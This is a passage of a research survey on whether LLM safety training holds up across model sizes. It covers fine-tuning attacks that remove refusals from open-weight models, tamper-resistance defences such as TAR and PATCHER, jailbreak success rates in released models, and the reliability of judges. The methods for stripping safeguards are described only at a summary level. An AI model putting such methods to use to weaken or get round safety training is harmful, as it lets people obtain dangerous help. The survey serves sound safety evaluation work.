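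## Whether safety training survives further fine-tuning at larger sizes

Meta-SecAlign and the other defences described so far protect a model whose weights are unchanged. Anyone who downloads open weights can train the model further and run it without any classifier the developer would have used.

### Why open weights need a separate test

Tests of a released model do not show how well its refusals survive further training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer chooses a defence once, before release. The attacker then studies the released weights and decides what to train on, how long to train and how often to restart.

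Refusals can also weaken by accident. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new data, and unless that data rewards refusing, the weights behind the refusals can change. Fraser and colleagues saw this in small models trained on ordinary instructions. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found it in much larger ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3 chat models on a collection that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals, and then asked them dangerous biology questions. The share of questions answered rose from 2% to 26% for the 1B model, from 0% to 86% for the 8B model, and from 3% to 77% for the 405B model.

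### How TamperBench measures tampering

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of 0.6B to 8B parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Some train the model on harmful data, some on harmless data, and one changes the model's internal states while it runs. The 21 include pretrained models, chat models and five versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added a defence.

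The result of tampering depends heavily on its settings, so the team ran an automatic search over settings for eight of the nine kinds, with 40 trials of each kind per model. This produced 320 altered copies of each model, and every copy needs a safety test and a utility test. The ninth kind required too much compute to search.

The safety test is StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A high score requires the model to comply and to give a specific, convincing answer. The utility test is MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. From each search, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful copy that had lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. For example, a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

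Without this limit, the search can select models that comply with everything but know very little. In one case, tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%. Such a model looks dangerous by its StrongREJECT score but would be little help to an attacker.

Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended 7B to 8B models reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than malicious fine-tuning. The undefended Llama 3 8B chat model averaged 0.35 across the harmless kinds and 0.85 across the malicious ones.

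Smaller models sometimes got lower harmfulness scores after malicious tampering, but this score can rise with model size because the answers get better, even if refusals hold up equally well. The pretrained Qwen3 0.6B model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8B version, although the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

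### Defences that prepare for tampering

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen recent defences into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but is meant to make the model lose its general ability in the process, which would leave the attacker with a useless model.

TAR (tampering attack resistance), introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), is the best-known example of anchoring. Ordinary safety training lowers a safety loss on the current weights θ. TAR first simulates an attack on a copy of the model, which gives altered weights A(θ), and measures the safety loss there. It then updates the original weights to reduce

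safety loss at A(θ) + λ × utility loss at θ.

For refusals, the safety loss is a form of DPO that is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The utility loss keeps the model's predictions and internal states on harmless text close to the originals, and λ sets how much this loss counts. Each update starts with a new simulated attack because the weights have changed since the last one.

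Hossain and colleagues applied TAR and six other defences to three 8B models: Qwen3 and the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3. Harmfulness in the table is the average after malicious tampering.

| Defence | What the training does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Simulates an attack and trains the attacked copy to keep refusing | Harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model, with no effect on the other two |
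| Booster | Simulates one step of harmful training and penalises what the model learns from it | Within 0.04 of the undefended Llama chat model and Qwen3 |
| CRL | Groups the internal states for harmful prompts so closely that the model cannot answer them in detail | Same as Booster |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons that respond to harmful requests and matter little for other tasks | Same as Booster |
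| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that undoing this damages general ability | Same as Booster |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing the internal states of selected layers | MMLU-Pro fell to 7–9% on both Llama models, and harmfulness was still at least 0.70 |
| CTRL | Rewrites training answers into text that the model finds more predictable | Same as T-Vaccine |

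MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a score of 7% to 9% is no better than guessing. CTRL itself may not have caused the drop, because the Llama chat model's score fell just as far when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same data without CTRL's rewriting. The training data or settings can do damage that looks like an effect of the defence, as the old answers in SecAlign's dataset did.

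### What TAR costs in utility

The version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers released did better than the team's own version. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious tampering it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR therefore does protect the model, but the measured benefit depends on the judge. It was larger with a second judge model, which gave the TAR version an average harmfulness score of 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76.

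Even before any tampering, the released TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap was due to formatting, because the TAR model failed to name an option by its letter in 22% of its answers. However, using a judge model that could recognise correct answers in any format raised the score only to 24%. TAR's developers had reported a drop from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an easier test.

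TamperBench's 10% limit excludes this damage because the limit applies only to what tampering removes from the defended model. An attacker who starts with the TAR model only has to keep its score above about 16%. For a developer, the loss before release will often matter more than the 0.12 gained afterwards, because few people would use such a weakened model.

### Longer attacks and weaker ones

Many defences fail when the attacker trains for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models of 7B to 8B, each under three attack settings, and measured harmfulness repeatedly during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. Under the strongest setting, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

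They argue that this happens because each defence is designed for a limited attacker. For example, it protects the model against small changes to its weights or against a short simulated attack. Further training moves the weights beyond that range, and nothing in the released model moves them back.

Only Zephyr-7B defended with VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples a model handles worst, withstood the attack. Its harmfulness stayed below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model answered 42.5% of general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Each run used a single random seed, and an even longer attack might have succeeded.

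Papers that propose defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the best defences have withstood only several hundred training steps when outside teams tested them.

The defences worked better against weaker tampering. Hossain and colleagues designed an attack with less training and only a small share of harmful examples. They then tuned two defences against it, Booster and a less compute-intensive form of TAR that simulates a single step. After tuning, harmfulness following this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for single-step TAR on the Llama chat model. For Booster on the pretrained Llama model, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41.

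Tuning also reduced the loss of utility in five of six cases. For example, it cut the drop in MMLU-Pro score from 14 points to 8 with Booster on the Llama chat model. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above with or without tuning.

These defences may therefore be useful when someone can limit the attacker's fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can cap the amount of training and screen the data, and a customer who trains on mostly harmless data is not trying to remove refusals. An attacker who has the weights can avoid both the cap and the screening.

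### TamperBench at 32B and 70B

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. The harmfulness scores after tampering were:

| | 8B version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 chat model (70B), harmful fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 (32B), harmful fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 (32B), a second kind of harmful training | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The searches on the larger models had 30 trials instead of 40, which can only have lowered their scores. Standard safety training was therefore no more durable at 32B or 70B than at 8B. The 0.93 is weaker evidence that it was less durable at 70B, because a more capable model also gives more specific and convincing answers. Hossain and colleagues publish separate refusal rates only for the models up to 8B, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.10 difference comes from fewer refusals.

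TamperBench tested the two larger models with only the safety training that Meta and Alibaba had given them and no added defence, so it does not show how TAR, Booster or similar methods behave at 70B. Its results do show that developers face the same problem at that size.

### Why nobody has shown a defended 70B model

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published tamper-resistance defence trained on a model of 30B or more. The nearest thing to a test of transfer stops at 8B. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained TAR and a self-destruction defence called SEAM on Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B. They then measured protection against an attack that needs no further training:

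| Attack success rate | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 68% | 59% | 85% |
| SEAM | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| TAR | 16% | 22% | 26% |

TAR prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded at 1B, and 69% at 8B. SEAM's share fell from 44% to 14%. This evidence is weak because it covers only three model sizes and an attack that neither defence was designed to resist, but it gives no reason to expect stronger protection at 70B.

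Computation is not the main obstacle to running TAR on a 70B model. The original version simulates 64 attack steps before each update. Kuo and colleagues made 750 updates, though with fewer simulated steps. A run with 750 updates and 64 simulated steps before each would take about 48,750 steps in all. If each step processed eight examples of 500 tokens, the run would process 195 million tokens. With a 70B model, that would take about 60 GPU-hours at the speed Meta reached in pretraining, or 230 at a tenth of the chip's peak speed.

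Memory figures are harder to find. On a 1.5B model, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured 71 GB for TAR and 35 GB for ordinary fine-tuning. If the ratio were the same at 70B, TAR would need about 2,260 GB, compared with 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning, or four servers instead of two.

Tuning the defence would multiply the cost, because each trial trains a new defence, and TamperBench used 30 trials to search for better settings. Thirty TAR runs at 70B would take up to 7,000 GPU-hours, or $17,500 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A full tampering test of the chosen model would require another 320 altered copies. If each took 10 GPU-hours, that would add 3,200 GPU-hours and $8,000. An academic team might afford this once but could not easily repeat it for several defences and random seeds.

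A team could not safely skip the tuning, because these methods are sensitive to their settings even at one size. Hossain and colleagues had to raise SDD's learning rate to 40 times the published value before the method had much effect, and cut CTRL's passes through the data from 50 to 5 to avoid destroying the model. TAR's performance also varies widely between studies. In the tests on the 1.5B model, the TAR-trained version had an attack success rate of 91% on one benchmark after harmful training, worse than the 56% for a model with ordinary safety training.

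PATCHER, the defence introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, reduces the computation needed for simulated attacks by reusing them. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 updates, it trains the model to give safe answers with both its normal weights θ and the altered weights θ + δ. Fifteen such rounds take 4,500 simulated attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack before each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

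On the 1.5B model, PATCHER cut the attack success rate from 56% to 18% when the attacker used the same kind of harmful data as the simulation. With a different harmful dataset, the rate fell only from 76% to 71%. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used about a quarter more memory, which makes it a more practical candidate for 70B models than TAR. So far its developers have tested it at 1.5B, 4B and 8B.

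All these methods are meant to preserve refusals or make them harder to remove. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that there is less for tampering to recover.

### The safety gap from 0.5B to 405B

The Safety Gap Toolkit covers a much wider range of sizes than TamperBench, but it also tests only models without added defences. Dombrowski and colleagues used it to ask how much more dangerous a model becomes once its refusals are gone. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability as

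knowledge accuracy × compliance rate.

Knowledge accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that the model gets right. The questions themselves are harmless, so refusals hardly affect the result. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the increase in the product of these two rates when someone removes the model's refusals.

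Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 60% and a large one 85%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after tampering. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the small model a score of 0.03 before tampering and 0.54 after, a gap of 0.51. The large model goes from 0.0425 to 0.765, a gap of about 0.72. Refusals were equally easy to remove from both models, but removing them exposed more capability in the large one because it was more accurate. As long as tampering leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap equals accuracy times the rise in compliance.

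The measured results for biology in the Llama 3 family, before and after harmful fine-tuning, follow this pattern only in part:

| | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
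| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale. It widens overall from 1B to 405B, but it is smaller at 70B than at 8B because the 70B model (Llama 3.3) already answered 18% of the dangerous requests as released. Llama 3.1 70B answered 39%, and its gap was only 0.34. A small gap is therefore not a sign of safety, since weak refusals also make the gap small.

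The product of accuracy and compliance after tampering is a better guide to the risk of releasing a model, and it rises at every step in the table. From 8B to 405B it grew by 28%, with accuracy up 16% and compliance up 10%, so more than half of the growth came from greater knowledge.

In the Qwen2.5 family, much of the widening came from the larger released models refusing more often. Before any tampering, the 0.5B model answered 74% of dangerous biology requests and the 72B model answered 21%. After harmful fine-tuning, the product was nearly the same at 7B (0.74), 32B (0.78) and 72B (0.77).

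Multiplying the two numbers is a rough method. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing, so the method overstates what small models know. A model may also answer real dangerous requests less accurately than harmless multiple-choice questions. The product also leaves out damage to the model's ordinary answers. In this family, harmful fine-tuning did less of that damage to the largest model, lowering the quality score on trivia questions from 97% to 92% at 405B, compared with 93% to 70% at 8B.

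### The limit of one eight-GPU server

The toolkit could remove refusals only from models that fit on one server. Dombrowski and colleagues used a server with eight H100 GPUs, which can hold a model of about 300B parameters at 16 bits. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that limit, and the toolkit could not split this step across two servers or apply it to a quantised model.

They therefore wrote separate code for the 405B model, stored its weights in 8 bits and fine-tuned it with LoRA. It differs from the other models in the series in number format, software and training set-up as well as size. Rounding to 8 bits has had little effect on safety results in small models, so the format alone probably did not change the 405B result much. A second way of removing refusals left 8B and 70B models complying with 98% to 99% of dangerous biology requests, but it did not work on the quantised 405B model. The 80%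 compliance at 405B may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve.

Dombrowski and colleagues expect that support for quantised models could let the toolkit handle models with more than a trillion parameters on the same hardware. The weights of such a model would fit at 4 bits, but rounding them to that precision can itself change how often the model refuses.

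## Comparisons of released models of different sizes

Surveys that test models as released require no training, so they can cover more and larger models than controlled experiments can. They help people choose between existing models, but they give only indirect evidence about how a particular defence behaves at different sizes, because each developer trains its models differently.

### Surveys disagree about the same families

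Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3B to 235B parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets and made 4.6 million calls to the models. They had a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, judge each response nine times and used the majority verdict. If a model wrote out its reasoning, the response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content. Li and colleagues tried several attack settings, took the highest attack success rate on each dataset and averaged the five results, so their score is close to a worst case.

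Size and safety had no general relationship across the sample. Larger models were safer in the Gemma 3 family and less safe in the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families. The safest model was gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking were also in the top three. All three are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models that reason before they answer.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 tests on 121 models. It groups the results into nine scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and averages these into an overall score. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the overall score rose quickly up to about 4B parameters and slowly after that. Qwen3.5, for example, scored 59.0 at 0.8B, 73.4 at 4B and 76.3 at 27B. Deniz and colleagues conclude that above 4B a developer's alignment method matters more than size.

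The overall score is a poor guide to jailbreaks, because it also covers factual accuracy, secure code, privacy and other properties. More than a quarter of Qwen3.5's gain between 0.8B and 4B came from making fewer false statements. The separate scores look quite different:

| Family and sizes | Resisting jailbreaks | Accepting harmless requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B, 70B) | 67.6, 58.3, 55.4, 47.8 | 81.9, 93.8, 90.3, 94.0 | 63.9, 71.8, 72.8, 74.0 |
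| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 53.5, 49.2, 49.7, 48.0 | 84.3, 90.0, 93.1, 94.6 | 61.1, 65.4, 69.4, 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8B, 2B, 4B, 27B) | 54.5, 62.8, 98.6, 99.5 | 69.0, 72.9, 78.5, 79.6 | 59.0, 63.5, 73.4, 76.3 |
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 87.7, 91.9 | 74.5, 72.4 | 76.3, 78.7 |

The largest Llama model scored 10 points higher overall than the smallest, but its resistance to jailbreaks was 20 points lower. Qwen3.5's jailbreak resistance rose sharply from the 2B model to the 4B model, while its score on a separate group of safety tests fell from 96.3 to 85.2. Size alone is unlikely to move two safety scores so far in opposite directions, so Alibaba may have trained the 4B model differently.

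*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), a much smaller study done for a hackathon, found a steep improvement with size. Pal gave 12 models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. With the jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5B to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B for Qwen2.5, and from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B for Llama.

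| Family | Li and colleagues | Deniz and colleagues, jailbreaks | Pal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Larger model less safe | Larger model slightly safer | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 | Larger models safer | Little change above 1B | Not tested |
| Llama 3 | Larger models less safe | Larger models less safe | Larger models much safer |
| Qwen | Larger models less safe | Qwen3.5 safer up to 4B, then level | Qwen2.5 much safer when larger |

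The range of sizes tested does not explain the conflict, because much of the improvement Pal found came between 7B and 72B, a range Li and colleagues also tested. But Pal ran the small models locally, quantized to 4 bits, and used the large ones through hosted services, which may add their own filters.

Even within one study, larger models can give harmful answers more often, equally often or less often than smaller ones. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the share of harmful answers rose from 0% for Llama 3 8B to 8.2% for Llama 3 70B, stayed at 17.8% for the 13B and 30B Jais models, and fell from 50.7% for the 7B AceGPT model to 39.7% for the 13B. With 73 prompts per test, the AceGPT difference could be due to chance.

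### The direction depends on the attack

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two larger models for comparison. Each model received 70 harmful questions, both directly and through 11 kinds of attack, and a 13B classifier judged the responses. The average attack success rate was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models.

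The rank correlation between model size and that average was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that a larger model was always easier to attack. But the average combines trends that run in opposite directions. In the SmolLM2 family, one attack succeeded on 34.3% of the questions with the 360M model and 61.4% with the 1.7B model. When Wang and colleagues asked the same questions directly, the rate fell from 52.9% with the smaller model to 44.3% with the larger. The rise under attack is too large to be chance, even with 70 questions, but the fall on direct requests could be chance.

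Their results for Qwen3 cover a wider range of sizes:

| Attack success | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| One automated attack | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| Another automated attack | 48.6% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| Average, including direct requests | 45.2% | 50.4% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

A team that used only one of these automated attacks would conclude either that the 14B model was far less safe than the 0.6B model or the opposite, depending on which attack it used.

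Some of the smallest models resist complicated attacks because they don't understand them. Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each answer was to what the attacker wanted, and found that the model families that best resisted complicated attacks also gave the least relevant answers. An irrelevant answer counts as a failed attack, so the attack success rate can rise with model size simply because larger models understand the attacks better.

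### Release date and post-training change along with size

The larger of two released models may also be newer, or have had more safety training.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tried to separate size from release date. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, without any jailbreak. A judge model counted a response as a violation if it broke a principle of the American Medical Association's code of ethics. For 45 open-weight models, their regression gives

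violation rate = 69.2% − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date,

where size is the logarithm of the parameter count and both variables are in standard deviations from the sample average. A model of average date and one standard deviation above average size would have a predicted violation rate of 58.7%. Both effects were statistically clear. Across all 72 models, those with fewer violations did not refuse harmless instructions noticeably more often, so general caution does not explain the result.

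This is the best evidence from released models that size is independently associated with safety, at least for plain requests. But the regression's predictions were typically off by about 15 points, which is more than the effect of one standard deviation in size. The regression also didn't include how much safety training each model received. If developers gave their largest models more of it, the estimated effect of size would include the effect of that extra training.

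Models of the same size show how much training can change the result:

- The average attack success rate across seven versions of the 1.1B TinyLlama chat model ranged from 25.7% to 58.8% in the tests by Wang and colleagues.
- The same tests gave 41.7% for a 2B MiniCPM model after supervised fine-tuning and 60.5% for the version with an added DPO stage. Wang and colleagues suspect that preference data aimed at helpfulness weakened its refusals.
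- Li and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Under one kind of attack, the success rate on one dataset rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

Deniz and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that alignment matters more than size. Training Llama 3.1 8B on DeepSeek-R1's outputs cut its "adversarial robustness" score from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures whether altered wording misleads a model on ordinary language tasks. The score for resisting jailbreaks fell much less, from 55.4 to 43.9. Still, training alone can easily produce a gap of 10 or 20 points between two released models.

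The size of an MoE model can be measured by total or active parameters, and the choice affects these comparisons. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B is one of the larger models in the survey by Li and colleagues by total parameters, but one of the smallest by active parameters. The geometric mean of the two, which matched fine-tuning losses in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, would put it at about 15B. In Pal's tests, Mixtral-8x7B had an attack success rate of 41.0%, which looks high for a model with 47B total parameters but fits between the dense 7B and 70B models if its size is taken as its 13B active parameters. Mixtral is also the oldest model in that sample, so its age could explain the result equally well.

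### Counting rules, judges and refusal styles

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. Surveys of released models can violate both conditions.

Switching reasoning on can reverse the trend with model size, and the size of the change depends on which outputs are counted. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on one dataset without their extra attacks. With reasoning off, unsafe responses fell from 8.8% at 8B to 7.0% at 32B. With reasoning on, they rose from 15.6% to 21.9%. Much of that rise came from harmful content in the reasoning, since the rate for final answers alone rose only from 11.5% to 13.3%. Li and colleagues also ran the attacks in both modes on models with a reasoning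 switch, so those models had more chances to fail in the worst-case score.

Judges can create differences too. If t is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of these that the judge detects and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Suppose two models both give harmful answers 30% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of each model's harmless answers. If the judge detects 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 70% of the second's, the measured rates of harmful answers are 30.5% and 24.5%. The second model looks safer only because its harmful answers are harder for the judge to recognise.

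Judge accuracy varies between models. Pal rechecked a tenth of the replies by hand and measured agreement with the judge on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 for replies from Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for those from the 0.5B version. Nearly a third of the 0.5B model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% at 72B. Even after Pal subtracted all these unclear replies from the attack success rates, most of the small models remained far less safe than the large ones, so unclear replies do not account for the whole trend.

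Two studies of the same model show roughly how much measured success rates can vary with the test setup. Using ready-made jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Pal measured a success rate of 70.8%, and Wang and colleagues measured 14.9%. The studies used different questions, judges, number formats and sampling settings. The 56-point gap is about as large as the gap between the 0.5B and 72B models in Pal's study.

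Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked four judge models against 6,642 human labels and found that they were, on average, only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The human labels covered only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most plain refusals. Judges probably do better across all the answers in a survey, but the flagged answers determine the attack success rate.

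Qwen3Guard-8B, the classifier Li and colleagues used, may have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found it 57 points less accurate on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. Li and colleagues used it on responses, where it may do better. Taking the majority of nine verdicts reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

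Released models also differ in refusal style. Among the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to accept fewer harmless requests (correlation −0.39). Larger Llama and Gemma 3 models accepted more harmless requests than smaller ones, but their resistance to jailbreaks was either no better or worse. The developers may have chosen a different balance between the two for the larger versions.

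### What a comparison within one family can settle

Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these problems, because the models have the same developer and usually similar architecture, data and release dates. Differences between companies, such as how strictly Google and Meta train their models to refuse, no longer affect the result.

Wang and colleagues point out that models in the same family often differ in undisclosed ways, including their data mixtures and alignment methods. Developers also often make small models by compressing larger ones or by training them on larger models' outputs, so a small model may inherit safety behaviour it would not have learned alone. The Llama family in *aiXamine* combines Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 at 8B and Llama 3.3 at 70B. Its low jailbreak score at 70B could come from Llama 3.3's unusually strong tendency to comply, which Dombrowski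 and colleagues also observed.

The most useful comparison would test several dense models from one generation with the same software and number format, using several attacks and a judge that people had checked at every model size. The Qwen3 results from Wang and colleagues come closest, with four sizes and identical attacks, but their judge was not checked separately at each size.

Even that comparison would not show whether a safety method transfers, because a survey tests only finished models. If a 70B model resists 90% of attacks, its safety training may have helped a lot, or the model might have resisted most of them without it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a copy of the same model without the safety training, which developers seldom release.

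### Learning safety rules and following hostile instructions

One explanation for the trends is that larger models learn safety rules better. If so, they should refuse direct requests more reliably, and most of the evidence supports this. The success rate of direct requests to Qwen3 fell from 35.7% to 20.0% as size increased, and the regression by Nakao and Takemoto is consistent with this. For StableLM 2, the rate was 18.6% at 12B, compared with 61.4% and 75.7% for two 1.6B versions. Howe and colleagues also found that refusals became more robust with size in Qwen2.5.

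The other explanation is that larger models follow hostile instructions better, so complicated attacks work on them more often. Among the small models, Wang and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated negatively with the success of direct requests (−0.71) but positively with the success of two of the more complicated attacks (0.54 and 0.55). Chen and colleagues suspected a similar effect in prompt injection, where the model that followed instructions best was also the easiest to redirect.

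Both can be true at once. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model understands it, with probability u, and then fails to refuse, with probability 1 − r:

success rate = u × (1 − r).

Suppose a small model understands 40% of attacks and refuses 30% of those it understands, so 28% of attacks succeed. If a larger model understands 95% and refuses 60% of those, 38% succeed. The larger model is easier to attack even though it refuses twice as often when it understands. If both models understand every direct request and refuse at the same rates as before, direct requests succeed 70% of the time on the small model and 40% on the larger one, which makes the larger model look much safer.

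Understanding cannot rise above 100%, so the second effect should fade once models understand nearly every attack. Wang and colleagues mostly tested models below 5B, where gaps in understanding are large, so their results may be weak evidence about the step from 8B to 70B. Pal's data also give the second explanation little support. The jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18 in all 12 models, and the increase was no greater in the large ones.

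Training can outweigh both effects. Wang and colleagues applied one form of adversarial training to three vulnerable models with 500M, 1.6B and 4B parameters, and the average success rate of attacks on them fell from 58% to about 10%. The training gave almost no protection against an attack spread over several messages, which was very different from the attack used in training.

Researchers could test the two explanations directly by putting harmless requests inside the same complicated prompts. If an 8B and a 70B model carried out the harmless versions equally often, a difference on the harmful versions would have to come from how often each model refuses.

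## Safety methods applied above 100B parameters

Few published safety results come from models above 100B parameters. Besides the prompt-injection defence on Llama 4 Scout and the tampering test on Llama 3.1 405B, most come from developers who trained a large model for general use and also measured its safety. These developers seldom train a smaller model in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much size affected the results. Ai2, however, applied nearly the same post-training at 8B, 70B and 405B.

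### Tülu 3 safety scores at three sizes

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes the six safety benchmarks that Ai2 ran after each stage of training. A judge model, WildGuard, classifies each response as a refusal or not. A response counts as correct if it refuses a harmful request or, on two of the benchmarks, answers a harmless one. The safety score is the average accuracy across the six benchmarks.

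| Safety score | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning (final) | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |

The final Tülu 3 scores are within 3 points of each other and do not rise or fall steadily with model size. On these tests, the recipe worked about as well at 405B as at 8B.

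The comparison has no scores for the pretrained models, so it is harder to tell how much the recipe improved each one. Tülu 3 was 10 points ahead of Meta's chat model at 8B and 12 points ahead at 70B, but level with it at 405B. The lead disappeared because Meta's 405B model scored 10 points higher than its 70B model. Hermes 3, another set of post-trained Llama models, scored 57.9 at 70B and 65.8 at 405B, so size alone does not bring a 405B model into the high eighties.

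Safety scores were highest after supervised fine-tuning at all three sizes. DPO then lowered them by 5.9 points at 8B, 5.4 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B. But it also made the models much better at answering ordinary requests, raising their AlpacaEval 2 scores from 12 to 34 at 8B, from 26 to 50 at 70B and from 30 to 50 at 405B. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded correct mathematics and, at the two smaller sizes, following precise instructions. It did not reward refusals, and Ai2 chose the final 8B checkpoint by its mathematics and instruction-following scores. This stage lowered safety scores by 1.7 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, and raised them by 1.2 at 405B.

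Whether safety training appears to transfer from the 70B model to the 405B model depends on the training stage at which they are compared. After supervised fine-tuning, the 405B model failed on 12.3% of the tests and the 70B model on 5.6%. The final models were much closer, at 13.3% and 11.7%.

### What the average leaves out

Lambert and colleagues also give separate results for each benchmark at 8B and 70B. Each cell shows the score after supervised fine-tuning and in the final model:

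| Benchmark | Prompts | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | 98.4 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | Plain and disguised harmful requests | 99.2 → 98.5 | 99.1 → 98.9 |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them | 90.4 → 93.3 | 91.1 → 92.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts based on 13 jailbreak methods | 95.8 → 85.5 | 95.3 → 86.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts in jailbreak style | 86.7 → 78.8 | 88.6 → 86.2 |
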